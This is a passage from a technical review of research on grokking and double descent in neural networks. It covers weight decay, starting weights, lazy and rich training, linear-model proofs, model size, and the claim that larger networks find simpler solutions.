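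In plain networks trained on addition modulo 113 without weight decay, accuracy on new sums stopped improving when examples began to collapse. With 64-bit arithmetic, the collapse came later and accuracy improved further. With smaller training sets, it came earlier, sometimes before accuracy on new sums had improved at all. This helps to explain why networks can grok without weight decay when they are trained on a larger part of the addition table.

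Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly:

*s*(*x*) = *x* + 1 for *x* ≥ 0, and *s*(*x*) = 1/(1 − *x*) for *x* < 0.

With this change, networks trained on 40% of the table grokked without weight decay, although with the ordinary softmax they had done no better than guessing. Their parameter norm rose considerably while they generalised, so grokking does not require the norm to fall.

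This need not contradict the efficiency theory, which concerns how much score a circuit produces per unit of norm. That ratio can improve while the norm grows. Prieto and colleagues cite earlier mathematical work which found that, in a broad class of networks, gradient descent keeps increasing the right answer's lead relative to the parameter norm after the network has fitted its data. This tendency would favour efficient circuits even without weight decay, as Varma and colleagues' reply requires. Softmax collapse would cut it short. The two accounts would then be compatible, with weight decay both favouring the rule and keeping the scores small enough for training to continue. This inference is plausible, but these experiments do not establish it.

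### Large starting weights

Other explanations trace the delay to the network's initial state. *Omnigrok*, by Liu and colleagues, argues that solutions that generalise lie within a narrow range of parameter norms, while solutions that merely fit the training data also exist at every larger norm. A network that starts with large weights quickly reaches a nearby solution that only fits the training data. The training loss is then almost flat, and only weight decay or some weaker influence brings the norm down.

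The length of the delay follows directly. If weight decay of strength γ shrinks the norm from *w*<sub>0</sub> as *w*<sub>0</sub> · exp(−γ*t*), the network reaches the norm *w*<sub>c</sub> at which it generalises after a time

*t* = ln(*w*<sub>0</sub>/*w*<sub>c</sub>) / γ.

If the starting norm is twice too large, this is about 0.7 units of time for γ = 1 and 23 units for γ = 0.03.

Liu and colleagues tested the formula by training one small network to imitate another. With starting weights twice the usual size, the network never generalised without weight decay. It generalised late with a weight decay of γ = 0.03 and quickly with γ = 1. The time to fit the training data did not depend on γ, while the time to generalise was inversely proportional to it. With starting weights half the usual size, the network generalised quickly at all three weight decay settings.

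In these experiments, grokking on real data also depended on small training sets. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, fitted the reviews within 100 steps but began to generalise only after about 1,000 steps. When a network was trained on molecules, the test loss fell late even without weight decay, which suggests that something else also moved the network towards better solutions.

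Networks also grok on arithmetic tables with starting weights of ordinary size, so large starting weights can't be the whole explanation. Liu and colleagues suggest that ordinary starting weights are effectively too large for these tasks. While the embeddings of the numbers are random, the later layers must learn about *p*<sup>2</sup> separate cases for a table with *p* numbers. Once the embeddings are well organised, about *p* cases remain, and a smaller weight norm is enough. In their runs, the norm rose while the network memorised and fell below its starting value when the network generalised. Keeping the norm low throughout training almost eliminated the delay. Varma and colleagues see no conflict with their own theory. They think large starting weights are one thing that can slow a network's learning of the rule, and they expect a different cause on arithmetic tables.

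*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* proposes nearly the same formula for arithmetic tasks, but with the weight decay multiplied by the learning rate. Across 293 runs, the delay was roughly inversely proportional to both the weight decay and the learning rate. Estimates of the delay made at the moment of memorisation were wrong by 35% on average. The derivation assumes that the network behaves almost like a linear model once it has fitted its data, which is doubtful for a network that is still forming a new algorithm. Manir and Rupa's results only partly fit an inverse law. Increasing the weight decay tenfold shortened the delay by a factor of almost nine in their plain networks, but by less than five in transformers.

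The weight norm often falls as networks grok, but it rose in Prieto and colleagues' experiments. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) describes the causal link between the norm and the delay before generalisation as unclear.

### From fixed features to learned ones

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, attribute the delay to a change in how the network learns. If fitting the data takes only a small relative change in the parameters, the network's output stays close to

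*f*(*x*, θ<sub>0</sub>) + *J*<sub>0</sub>(*x*) · (θ − θ<sub>0</sub>),

where θ<sub>0</sub> are the starting parameters and *J*<sub>0</sub> records how the output responds to small changes in each of them. This is a linear model whose features come from the random starting weights. Researchers call such training lazy. In rich training, the parameters move far enough for the network to develop new features, such as the circles that represent numbers in modular addition.

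On this account, a network groks when it first fits the data with its random starting features and only later learns better ones. Kumar and colleagues give three conditions for this: the starting features must be poorly suited to the task, training must start in the lazy regime, and there must be enough data for the network to generalise eventually, but not so much that test loss falls along with training loss. They report evidence from handwritten digits, one-layer transformers and networks trained to imitate other networks.

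Large starting weights make lazy training more likely, so this account covers many of the same cases as *Omnigrok*. It also suggests other ways to remove the delay. *Position* (2025), which argues for studying simple layered linear models first, lists several, including smaller starting weights and larger target values. Both mean the network has to move further relative to its starting point. *Position* reports that Kumar and colleagues found such changes removed the delay in various settings.

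Jiang, Voronin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent*, tested the account by speeding up the lazy phase, in which a network learns different patterns at very different rates. Their Levenberg-Marquardt method changes a rate of λ to λ/(μ + λ). With μ = 1, rates of 100 and 1 become 0.99 and 0.5, so the slow pattern takes about twice as long as the fast one instead of a hundred times. In networks trained on handwritten digits, with starting weights eight times the usual size, the method shortened the delay, as predicted. But the networks reached a lower final accuracy, and the team had to switch back to ordinary gradient descent to recover it. Speeding up the lazy phase apparently doesn't by itself produce good features. The parameter norm rose, fell or stayed level depending on the training method, although all the networks eventually generalised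 to some extent.

The mathematics of the transition is incomplete. Lyu and colleagues proved in 2024 that certain networks with weight decay switch sharply from the lazy to the rich regime. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slow phase that leads to the rich one. Xu, Vardi and Safran point out in *To Grok Grokking* (2026) that a proof of grokking must also show that the early solution does badly on new data and the late one does well, and they say that earlier work had not proved the whole sequence.

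### Proofs in linear models

Xu and colleagues supply a complete proof for ridge regression, or linear regression with weight decay, when the model has more parameters than examples.

The two-parameter model used earlier to introduce inductive bias shows the mechanism. Trained on one example with inputs (1, 2) and answer 5, it went from (0, 0) to (1, 2). If it starts from (4, −2) instead, it also predicts 0 for this example, so gradient descent makes the same change and ends at (5, 0). This fits the example perfectly but still includes all of the starting point (4, −2), because that part has no effect on the prediction for the training example. Only weight decay removes it. If each step shrinks it by 0.01%, halving it takes about 6,900 steps, while fitting the example can take just a few. As it shrinks, the prediction for the new input (2, 1) drifts from 10 to about 4, which is grokking if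 the true parameters are (1, 2).

With learning rate η and weight decay λ, the part of the parameters that the training data leave undetermined is multiplied by 1 − ηλ at each step. The training error shrinks faster, at a rate that hardly depends on λ when λ is small. Halving the weight decay therefore doubles the time to generalise but barely changes the time to fit the training data. Larger starting weights lengthen both times, but only logarithmically.

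One of Xu and colleagues' experiments used 100 examples, 1,000 inputs and a weight decay of 0.0001. By their bounds, the training loss should fall below 0.01 within about 1,500 steps, while the test loss should take at least about 12,000. Reducing the weight decay to a tenth raises the lower bound for the test loss to about 120,000 steps. The measured times followed the bounds closely. The delay also changed in similar ways in two-layer networks that trained all their weights, although the target there was simply to output zero.

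This kind of delay can happen without the model learning anything general. In the experiment with 1,000 inputs, a model that always predicts zero would have a test loss of 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.01. The regression model's test loss falls below the threshold once the model has lost its random starting weights, whether or not it has learned much about the true function. The theorem also covers harder cases, where there are enough examples to determine the function well.

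Factors other than weight decay and large starting weights can also delay generalisation, even in simple models. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) studies a model with one input that always indicates the right label and many irrelevant inputs that fit the training labels by chance. The model learns to use the first input slowly because that input is weak, with strength ε, and its contribution is the product of two parameters. Meanwhile, the irrelevant inputs quickly produce high training accuracy, so the model generalises late even without weight decay.

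Weight decay can also prevent the model from generalising. The useful input ends up with a share of

max(0, 1 − λ/(ε*q*))

of its full contribution, where *q* is the part of the training labels that the irrelevant inputs can't fit. With 400 examples and 360 irrelevant inputs, *q* is about 0.1. For λ = 0.001, the share is about 0.9 if ε is 0.1 but zero if ε is 0.01, and in the experiment with ε = 0.01 the model did not grok. This may be a simple version of what happens when too much weight decay stops a network from learning a table. With more irrelevant inputs than examples, the model can fit the labels perfectly without the useful input, and its test accuracy ends at the level of guessing.

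Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models*, find delayed generalisation in a linear classifier with neither weight decay nor large starting weights. The classifier divides two classes by the sign of *w*·*x* + *b*, and the best boundary has *b* = 0. If one class has more examples close to the boundary, training pushes *b* away from zero and shifts the boundary. The shift is *b* divided by the length of *w*. That length grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so halving the shift can mean going from 1,000 steps to a million. Test accuracy therefore recovers very slowly, long after the classifier has got the training examples right.

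### The delay and the preference for the rule

Since so many different conditions produce a delay, its length says little about the solution that a network eventually reaches. Xu and colleagues conclude that grokking results from particular training conditions and is not an inherent failure of deep learning. Further experiments by Prieto and colleagues support this for arithmetic tables. They changed gradient descent so that each step leaves out the component along the current parameters θ:

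step direction = −(*g* − (θ·*g* / θ·θ) θ),

where *g* is the gradient of the training loss. This prevents a network from lowering the loss merely by scaling up its parameters. A transformer trained in this way on subtraction modulo 113 got all new examples right within 400 steps, without weight decay and without a phase of memorising first. In another experiment, they represented each number by a random string of 14 binary digits instead of its own separate symbol. This made the table harder to memorise, and accuracy on training and new sums rose together.

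The networks in these experiments still generalised when the delay was gone, so they do not need the delay to find a general solution. Ungrokking provides separate evidence about which solution training favours, because it starts from networks that already have the rule. If training favoured memorised answers only because networks learn them faster, these networks would keep the rule. But Varma and colleagues' networks lost it when the training set was small enough. The preference therefore depends on how efficient each solution is relative to the other, and with too little data it favours memorisation.

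The claim that a general rule can displace memorised answers holds up well for these tasks, but the displacement can also go the other way. It is uncertain how far this extends to other tasks. In modular addition, some circuits are efficient but slow to learn, others are inefficient but quick to learn, and there is nothing in between. Varma and colleagues say that their explanation of the sudden jump in test accuracy relies on this gap. They expect realistic tasks such as language modelling to involve many circuits that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed.

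## What model size does to grokking

Most grokking experiments keep the network at one size and change its data, weight decay or starting weights, but parts (c) and (d) of the claim are about what happens as networks grow. Size could affect the order in which a network memorises and generalises, or the solution it has at the end of training. These two effects are easy to confuse because a single check during training can't distinguish a network that will never generalise from one that has not done so yet.

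### One process on two axes?

Double descent appears both as networks grow and as training goes on. *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent* proposes that grokking does too, because networks learn different patterns at different speeds. A pattern here is any mechanism that a network uses to classify examples. At time *t*, pattern *i* gets a training example right with probability

*p*<sub>i</sub>(*t*) = γ<sub>i</sub> / (1 + exp(−α<sub>i</sub>(*t* − *b*<sub>i</sub>))).

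This is an S-shaped curve, where γ<sub>i</sub> is the highest value it can reach, α<sub>i</sub> its speed and *b*<sub>i</sub> its midpoint. The network gets a training example right if at least one pattern does. Each pattern also has a generalisation score, the share of new examples it gets right. If several patterns fit the same example, the model averages their scores, unless one of them is the "preferred" pattern, in which case the model uses only that pattern's score.

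Three patterns are enough to produce both double descent and grokking: a fast heuristic that generalises well, a slightly slower pattern that overfits, and a slow, preferred pattern that generalises well. If the heuristic covers many examples, test accuracy rises, falls and rises again, as in double descent. If the heuristic covers very few examples and the slowest pattern covers all of them, test accuracy stays low and then jumps, as in grokking.

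Predicted test accuracy depends heavily on which pattern training favours. Suppose that by the end of training the overfitting pattern, with a score of 0, and the slow, general pattern, with a score of 1, both fit every training example. Test accuracy is then 100% if the slow pattern is preferred and 50% if neither is. The model therefore relies on an assumption that training favours the general pattern, and includes no explanation of why it would.

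If adding parameters works like adding training time, grokking should also appear across networks of different sizes. To test this, the researchers trained two-layer transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for up to 400,000 steps. As width increased, test loss first fell, then rose steeply around the width at which the networks could fit the training set, and then fell again. Training accuracy became high at smaller widths than test accuracy did, which the researchers call model-wise grokking. They trained only one network for each data point, so it is hard to tell how much the outcome varies between runs.

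The researchers also found a fast heuristic in a real network. Early in training, the network learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which briefly lifts test accuracy above chance. Its accuracy on the other held-out entries then drops below chance, probably because each answer occurs only once for a given divisor. So an answer memorised for one entry is never right for a held-out entry with the same divisor.

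The analogy between grokking and double descent has several limits. Power and colleagues regard the two as distinct because grokking's generalisation comes far past the interpolation threshold, whereas the peak in double descent lies close to it. Stronger weight decay acts like a smaller network in double descent, but in grokking it usually speeds up generalisation, which the researchers suggest happens because it hinders memorisation. Cheng and Spiegel also saw a second descent with random labels, where there is no general pattern to learn, so pattern learning can't be the whole explanation of double descent.

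De Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025), in *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, draw the parallel only over training time. They propose that a network first fits its data quickly, then slowly compresses what it has learned by discarding details of the inputs that don't help predict the labels. To track the compression, they estimated the mutual information between the inputs and a hidden layer's activity, which measures how much the activity reveals about the inputs. If their proposal is right, the mutual information should rise while the network fits its data and fall afterwards.

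A two-layer transformer was trained without weight decay on division modulo 96 and on the table of rearrangements of five objects. On division, the training error almost vanished after about 5,000 steps. Around the same time, the mutual information peaked and the test error began its second descent. The network finished generalising after about 100,000 steps. On rearrangements, the peak and the second descent both came at about 100,000 steps.

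This support is weaker than it seems. Generalisation and the second descent both start with a change in test performance, so their coinciding is unsurprising. On rearrangements, the timing may even count against the proposal. Power and colleagues' networks fitted that table within 10,000 steps. If De Mello Koch and Ghosh's network fitted it as quickly, compression began long after it had fitted its data. They also didn't vary the network's size, so their results don't show whether a larger network behaves like one that has trained for longer.

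### Four regimes of model and data size

In *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024) start instead from circuit efficiency, the idea that training favours whichever solution needs smaller weights. They trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113, with 11 random seeds per setting. They varied the number of training sums and the hidden size, which is the number of values the network uses to represent each symbol.

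They measured how two quantities change as the network grows. One is how much it can memorise, which they tested by giving the whole table random labels and counting how many the network got right. This amount rises with size. The other is the critical dataset size, above which the general rule is the more efficient solution. It falls with size. Networks with a hidden size of 32 needed about 4,000 sums to generalise almost perfectly, while networks with a hidden size of 64 needed about 3,000. The two curves cross, which gives four regimes:

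| Regime | Condition | Example | Course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | More data than the network can memorise | Hidden size 8, 3,000 sums | Memorises some sums, then partly generalises while training accuracy is still rising |
| Ungrokking | The network can memorise all the data, and the data is below the critical size | Hidden size 32, 2,600 sums | Memorises and does not generalise |
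| Semi-grokking | Data close to the critical size | Hidden size 32, 3,000 sums | Memorises, then reaches middling test accuracy |
| Grokking | The network can memorise all the data, and the data is above the critical size | Hidden size 64, 3,000 sums | Memorises, then generalises almost perfectly |

Varma and colleagues used "ungrokking" for a network that loses a rule it has learned, while Huang and colleagues used it for one that never learns the rule.

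Under this scheme, double descent should appear only when data is scarce. With 2,600 sums, test accuracy rose with hidden size, dropped to zero for hidden sizes between 24 and 40, and then rose again. With 3,000 sums it only dipped, at hidden sizes between 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it rose steadily. A harder rule should raise the critical dataset size and so deepen the dip. Huang and colleagues confirmed this with (*a* + *b*)<sup>2</sup> modulo 113, where accuracy with 3,000 examples fell to zero at a hidden size of 24.

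This double descent differs from the one in linear regression, where a model near the threshold amplifies noise, because the labels here contain no noise. The smallest networks find part of the rule because they can't lower their training loss enough by memorising. Medium-sized networks can memorise everything, and with so little data, memorising is also more efficient than learning the rule. For larger networks, the rule is more efficient again. This account fits the parameter norm, which rises when small networks generalise and falls when large ones grok.

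The evidence has gaps. Huang and colleagues inferred which solution a network had from its test accuracy, without examining its internal computation. They also compared networks at the end of training, and a few of their medium-sized networks might have generalised later, since some of Varma and colleagues' networks needed millions of epochs near the critical dataset size. It is also unclear why the critical dataset size falls as networks grow. The evidence for this fall comes from accuracy curves, not from measurements of the norm that each solution needs at each network size.

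In another experiment, Huang and colleagues made networks learn a rule and memorise at the same time by mixing 3,000 addition sums with between 3,000 and 6,000 subtraction problems that had random answers. A network now had to be about 1,570 times larger than before to do well on new sums, and the number of random answers made little difference. These figures come from the best of three runs at each size. Huang and colleagues suggest that the random answers force the network to keep memorising, so it learns the rule only if it has plenty of spare capacity. If this explanation is right, the larger networks learned the rule in addition to storing the random answers, which would be evidence against part (d), the claim that rules increasingly replace memorisation.

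### Memorising and generalising as a race

Huang and colleagues' regimes depend mainly on which solution is more efficient. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, ask which solution a network reaches first. In their experiments, grokking did not begin at the smallest model size that could memorise the data.

They trained two-layer transformers on half of the division table for each of the ten primes from 97 to 139. They ran each setting with ten random seeds, a weight decay of 1 and a limit of 5,000 epochs. They varied only the width *d* of the network, which has 32*d*<sup>2</sup> + (2*p* + 9)*d* parameters for the prime *p*.

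They first measured capacity, the number of bits of random data that a network can store. Following the method of Morris and colleagues, they trained networks on random labels and added up

log<sub>2</sub> *V* + log<sub>2</sub> *q*<sub>i</sub>

over all the examples, where *V* is the number of possible symbols and *q*<sub>i</sub> is the probability that the network gives to the label of example *i*. A network that guesses evenly scores zero, and one that is certain of every label scores log<sub>2</sub> *V* bits per example. For each network size, they took the highest total over a range of dataset sizes. This maximum grew by about 0.785 bits per parameter.

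For *p* = 113, half the table has 6,328 entries. There are 115 possible symbols (113 numbers, the division sign and the equals sign), so each random label takes about 6.85 bits. All the labels together take about 43,300 bits, which matches the capacity of a network of width 38, with about 55,000 parameters.

Song and Ye then measured two times for each size of network. The memorisation time is the number of epochs needed to get 99% of the labels right on random data that takes as many bits to store as the training half of the table. The generalisation time is the number of epochs needed to get 99% of the held-out division entries right. The memorisation time depended almost entirely on *f*, the share of the network's capacity that the data fills:

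memorisation time ≈ 12.07 · exp(11.11*f*) epochs.

For *p* = 113, a network with about 110,000 parameters has *f* = 0.5 and needs about 3,100 epochs to memorise. A network five times as large has *f* = 0.1 and needs about 37 epochs. The formula fits values of *f* from about 0.02 to 0.51. The fit excludes 1,076 of the 4,400 runs because they didn't finish within 5,000 epochs, so it probably understates the time for small networks.

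Larger networks both memorise and generalise faster, but memorisation speeds up more. Doubling a network from 110,000 to 220,000 parameters cuts the memorisation time from about 3,100 epochs to about 190. The generalisation time is roughly proportional to *P*<sup>−1.11</sup>, where *P* is the number of parameters, so doubling the network cuts it to a little under half.

There are three regimes, depending on the network's size. The smallest networks fit neither the training entries nor the new ones. Somewhat larger networks learn the rule with no delay, because they learn it before they can memorise the training entries. Networks above a certain size memorise first and generalise later, which is grokking. A larger network learns the rule sooner than a small one, but it groks because it also memorises sooner.

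For several primes, including 113, the smallest networks that succeeded on both training and new entries had slightly fewer parameters than they would have needed to store the training labels. Their solution was therefore more compact than a table of random labels. Somewhat larger networks had the capacity to memorise, but they still showed no delay between learning the training entries and succeeding on new ones.

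### How well the race predicts grokking

Song and Ye count a network size as grokking consistently only if all ten runs reach 99% accuracy on the training entries before they reach 98% on new entries. Across the ten primes, the smallest such size rose closely with the size at which the two measured times were equal (rank correlation 0.988) and was typically about 32% below it. The size at which the two times were equal also predicted the start of grokking better than capacity did.

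However, the agreement partly follows from how the times were measured, because the generalisation time and the delay come from the same accuracy curve on the division task. Only the memorisation time comes from separate runs.

The pattern also held for addition and multiplication, though consistent grokking started further below the predicted size. Other changes were harder to test, since Song and Ye often couldn't locate both the crossing and the start of grokking within their training limits. They found both in 19 of 42 cases when they varied the weight decay, but in only 2 of 25 when they varied the number of layers, so it is unclear whether the account applies to deeper networks.

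The delays are also very short compared with those in early grokking experiments. Song and Ye repeated 24 of their settings, and the shortest delay in any of them was at most 16 epochs. At *p* = 113 an epoch is 13 training steps, whereas Power and colleagues' network took hundreds of thousands of steps to generalise on division. The heavy weight decay and the large share of the table used for training probably explain much of the difference. It is therefore an open question whether network size also determines the very long delays.

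The accuracy measurements may also have hidden some delays. The networks were trained with dropout, which was left on when measuring training accuracy but turned off when measuring accuracy on new entries. On random labels, turning it off for both made the measured memorisation time two to fourteen times shorter, and the change was largest in narrow networks. Some small networks that seemed to generalise as soon as they fitted their training data may therefore have fitted it a little earlier.

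### A limit on grokking

If memorising has to win the race for a network to grok, then on some tasks no network should grok consistently. To find out when, Song and Ye fitted a formula to each time, using only settings in which *f* was at least 0.22:

generalisation time ≈ 8.02 × 10<sup>8</sup> · *p*<sup>−0.452</sup> · *P*<sup>−1.11</sup>

memorisation time ≈ 2.94 · exp(15.5*f*).

The constants for memorisation differ from the earlier ones because the fit covers a different range of *f*. For a network with a million parameters and *p* = 113, these formulas give a memorisation time of about 7 epochs and a generalisation time of about 21, so the network should grok. For *p* = 197, the predicted memorisation time rises to about 54 epochs because the table is larger, and the predicted generalisation time falls slightly to about 16, so the network should generalise at once.

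A much larger network would memorise the larger table faster, but it would also learn the rule faster. According to the formula, the memorisation time never falls below about 3 epochs, while the generalisation time keeps falling. Each small prime therefore has a range of network sizes in which memorising is faster than generalising. This range shrinks as *p* grows and disappears at about *p* = 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Both this prime and the corresponding *f*, about 0.07, lie outside the values used for the fit. The formulas also imply that very large networks would stop grokking on small primes, but Song and Ye don't consider this established.

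They tested the limit with primes up to 199. Consistent grokking became rarer as the prime grew, and did not occur at 193, 197 or 199 with any network size they tried. It did occur in five settings above the predicted limit: three at *p* = 173, one at 181 and one at 191. The limit applies to the delay, because networks could still generalise at *p* = 199. Of the 190 runs at that prime, 157 generalised without delay, 30 had some delay, and 3 gave no clear result.

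Song and Ye also measured both times directly for six primes from 173 to 197. The two curves still crossed, contrary to the formulas, and they count these cases as failures of the extrapolation. Training on a smaller share of the table leaves less to memorise, so grokking was also predicted to return at *p* = 197 when the share was reduced. It did, starting at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the table, 210,000 with 30% and 110,000 with 25%.

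The decline of grokking at large primes is therefore well supported, but the exact limit is not. That limit also depends on counting a network size only if every run shows a delay. At *p* = 197, one size is excluded even though eight of its ten runs showed a delay.

### The same race with more data

The share *f* rises when the network shrinks, but also when the dataset grows. If the race explains the order of learning, more data should also make a network learn the rule first. So, Lee and No (2026), in *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization*, found this on a different task. Small transformers read two strings of five letters and wrote out a six-by-six table of scores, which biologists use to align DNA sequences. Each score inside the table follows from three neighbouring ones:

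*M*<sub>i,j</sub> = max(*M*<sub>i−1,j−1</sub> + *s*, *M*<sub>i−1,j</sub> − 5, *M*<sub>i,j−1</sub> − 5),

where *s* is 5 if the two letters match and −4 if they don't.

To compare learning the rule with memorising, So and colleagues attached four random bits to every answer. A network can work out the table in each answer from the rule, but it can only memorise the bits. With few examples, the networks learned the training tables and the bits at a similar pace and failed on new strings. With many examples, they learned the training tables well before the bits, although the tables are much longer, and accuracy on new strings rose early. Whether a network memorises first therefore depends on the amount of data as well as the network.

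The networks reached high accuracy on new strings in the fewest training steps with a medium-sized dataset, and needed more steps with larger ones. Each step uses a fixed number of examples, so the network sees each example less often when the dataset is larger. When So and colleagues counted passes through the data instead of steps, larger datasets needed fewer passes.

So and colleagues traced part of the slowdown to accidental patterns in small samples. In one task, each cell in a row of 20 becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours was 1. If the starting rows are random, neither neighbour alone predicts the result. In a small sample, though, one neighbour will predict it slightly better than chance, and this correlation weakens as the sample grows. They strengthened such correlations by training only on starting rows with 13 to 15 ones. With large datasets, the networks then learned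 the rule in fewer steps, as measured on ordinary random rows.

This kind of clue works only on the training data, as a misleading shortcut does, but here it seems to have helped the networks find the rule. Changing the starting rows also altered other properties of the inputs, so the clues may not be the only cause. So and colleagues found the slowdown on score tables in networks with three to six layers and in one with eight, but they didn't study the effect of size separately.

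### Size and the final solution

In Song and Ye's experiments, size mainly changed the order of learning, because nearly all the networks above the smallest sizes eventually generalised. In *Too Big to Think*, Barron and White (2025) report that size also changed the outcome, in the opposite direction to part (d). They trained transformers of four sizes to add and subtract single digits, but left out 5 + 7, 7 + 5, 5 − 7 and 7 − 5. In a separate experiment, they trained the same designs to recite 50 sentences about capital cities.

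| Parameters (arithmetic) | Problems in training | Withheld problems, 10 attempts each | Capital cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,460 | All right | 40 of 40 | 8.2% |
| 5,260 | All right | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 19,940 | All right | 0 of 40 | 100% |
| 10.63 million | All right | 0 of 40 | 100% |

Barron and White conclude that a small network has to find the structure in its data because it can't store the examples, while a larger one stores them without going on to find the structure. The largest network still failed on all four withheld problems after 1.5 million steps.

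The design is too weak to support such a general conclusion. The contrast rests on four withheld problems, and Barron and White report no repeated runs with different seeds. The scores come from the best of about 120 checks during training, and those checks included the withheld problems. The largest network also had six layers instead of one, and its learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, was a thousandth of the others'. Barron and White got the same pattern when they repeated the experiments with equal weight decay and dropout, but the difference in learning rate remained. However, that difference can't explain why the two middle networks failed, because they used the same learning rate as the smallest.

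The smallest network did not learn arithmetic in general. On problems with numbers up to 19, excluding those with only single-digit numbers, it got none of the additions and 4.75% of the subtractions right. Barron and White describe its success as narrow extrapolation.

The network may not have been too small to memorise. The 196 training problems have 19 possible answers for each operation, so storing the correct answers would take about 830 bits. At 0.785 bits per parameter, its 1,460 parameters could store about 1,100 bits. Capacity varies between designs, so this is only a rough comparison, but it casts doubt on the idea that lack of room forced the network to find a rule.

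The results are compatible with Huang and colleagues' scheme if 196 examples is below the critical dataset size for all the larger networks. Memorising would then be the more efficient solution for each of them, and more training would not help them generalise. With 2,600 sums, Huang and colleagues also saw small networks generalise to some extent while medium-sized ones only memorised. However, test accuracy recovered in their still larger networks, but not in Barron and White's. The network with 5,260 parameters got a couple of the withheld additions right early in training but got them wrong after 5,000 steps. Memorisation may have displaced a partial rule in that network, which would be the reverse of grokking.

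Barron and White also trained each network on arithmetic and capital cities together. None of the networks then solved a withheld problem, and the smallest got fewer than 40% of the arithmetic problems right. The two largest reproduced every capital but failed on the combinations of 5 and 7. Huang and colleagues' largest networks learned addition alongside random answers, but they had 3,000 sums to learn from. Evidently, a network with spare capacity also needs enough examples before it learns the rule.

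## The argument that larger networks find simpler solutions

Experiments on modular arithmetic show how size affects when a network finds a rule, but not why a larger network should do better than a smaller one when both fit their training data perfectly. According to part (c) of the claim, the larger network does better because it finds a simpler solution. Belkin and colleagues gave the original argument in a single paragraph, and Hubinger turned it into a general claim about large models.

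### The argument in steps

1. Past the interpolation threshold, many functions fit the training data perfectly.
2. The inductive bias of training picks one of them.
3. This bias favours simple functions, which tend to do better on new data.
4. A larger network offers more functions that fit, and some of them are simpler than any that a smaller network offers.
5. A larger network therefore ends up with a simpler function and does better on new data.

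Hubinger's first post, *Understanding “Deep Double Descent”*, explains the peak in test error in the same way. At the threshold, a network may have only one realistic way to fit its data, so the bias toward simplicity has no effect. If some labels are wrong, that fit is likely to be bad. A larger network can fit the same wrong labels in many ways, and the bias can lead training to a simpler one.

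Belkin and colleagues wrote that larger classes of functions contain fits that have "smaller norm and are thus 'simpler'", and they named smoothness as the appropriate bias for their datasets. Hubinger's quotation leaves out both the norm and the smoothness, so it reads as a broader claim about simplicity in general.

His second post, *Inductive biases stick around*, also makes part of the argument in reverse. Once the training error is zero, he reasons, any further improvement must come from the inductive bias, so if that bias is roughly a preference for simplicity, the larger network must be simpler. This can't serve as evidence for step 5, because it infers simplicity from better performance and then uses simplicity to explain that performance. Testing step 5 requires a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on the test error.

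Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who later co-wrote the circuit-efficiency theory of grokking, replied that one can also reason in the opposite direction. He started from the view that larger models are more complex and concluded that something strange was going on in double descent. He accepted that it occurs in some situations but doubted that it occurs in most realistic ones.

### Three meanings of "simple"

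A solution can be simple because its parameter norm is small, or because it is smooth, meaning that small changes to the input change the output only slightly. It can also be simple because it can be described in a few bits. The length of its shortest possible description is called its Kolmogorov complexity, and the length of any compressed version gives an upper limit on it.

John Maxwell, another commenter on Hubinger's second post, pointed out that the smoothest function isn't always the one with the shortest description. A tall square wave, which jumps between two values at regular intervals, takes one line to describe but isn't smooth. A curve that moves up or down by 0.01 at random at each of 1,000 points is never steep, but specifying it takes about 1,000 bits. An extreme case is the rule for telling whether a string of 0s and 1s has an odd or even number of 1s. The rule fits in one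 line, but changing any digit changes the answer.

The norm differs from both because it is a property of the parameters, not of the function they compute. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight, replaces negative results with zero, and multiplies by a second weight. The weights 1 and 1 give the same function as 10 and 0.1, but the norm is about 1.4 for the first pair and 10 for the second.

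Small weights can also hold a lot of information. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues, 2024) estimates the information in a parameter as log(λ/δ), where λ is its maximum size and δ its precision. With λ = 1 and δ = 0.001, that is about 10 bits. Halving λ, as weight decay might, reduces this by only one bit.

In parts (a), (b) and (d) of the claim, a general rule is short to specify, so evidence that larger networks are smoother or have smaller norms doesn't show that they are more likely to find one. Hubinger doubts that larger models have lower Kolmogorov complexity, because their weights contain so much noise. He suspects that their complexity would be lower if one could count only the "essential complexity".

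### Many fits and a bias that chooses

Step 1 is true of any network that has more than enough capacity to memorise its data, but some important networks lack that capacity. Shah expects powerful AI systems to have far too few parameters to fit their data perfectly, in which case the argument doesn't apply to them. Belkin and colleagues make a similar point about ImageNet, estimating that a perfect fit may take about a billion parameters. That estimate looks too high, since Zhang and colleagues' Inception network fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with far fewer.

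Shah's point is stronger for language models. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) say that a fixed amount of computation is best used by training a model with about one parameter for every 20 tokens of training text. Many developers use even fewer parameters per token because smaller models are cheaper to run.

Step 2 holds exactly in linear regression, where gradient descent starting from zero reaches the fit with the smallest norm. Something must also determine which fit a deep network reaches, but people disagree about whether its influence begins at the threshold. The commenter samsamoa objected that stopping training early removes the peak, and that greater capacity and better inductive bias both seem to improve performance smoothly across all sizes. Hubinger agreed about early stopping but maintained that larger models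 also have better inductive biases.

According to Shah, the bias matters less when the dataset grows and the model stays the same size, and more when the model grows and the dataset stays the same. Developers of language models usually increase both, so under his rule the bias could come to matter either more or less.

### How strong the preference for simple functions is

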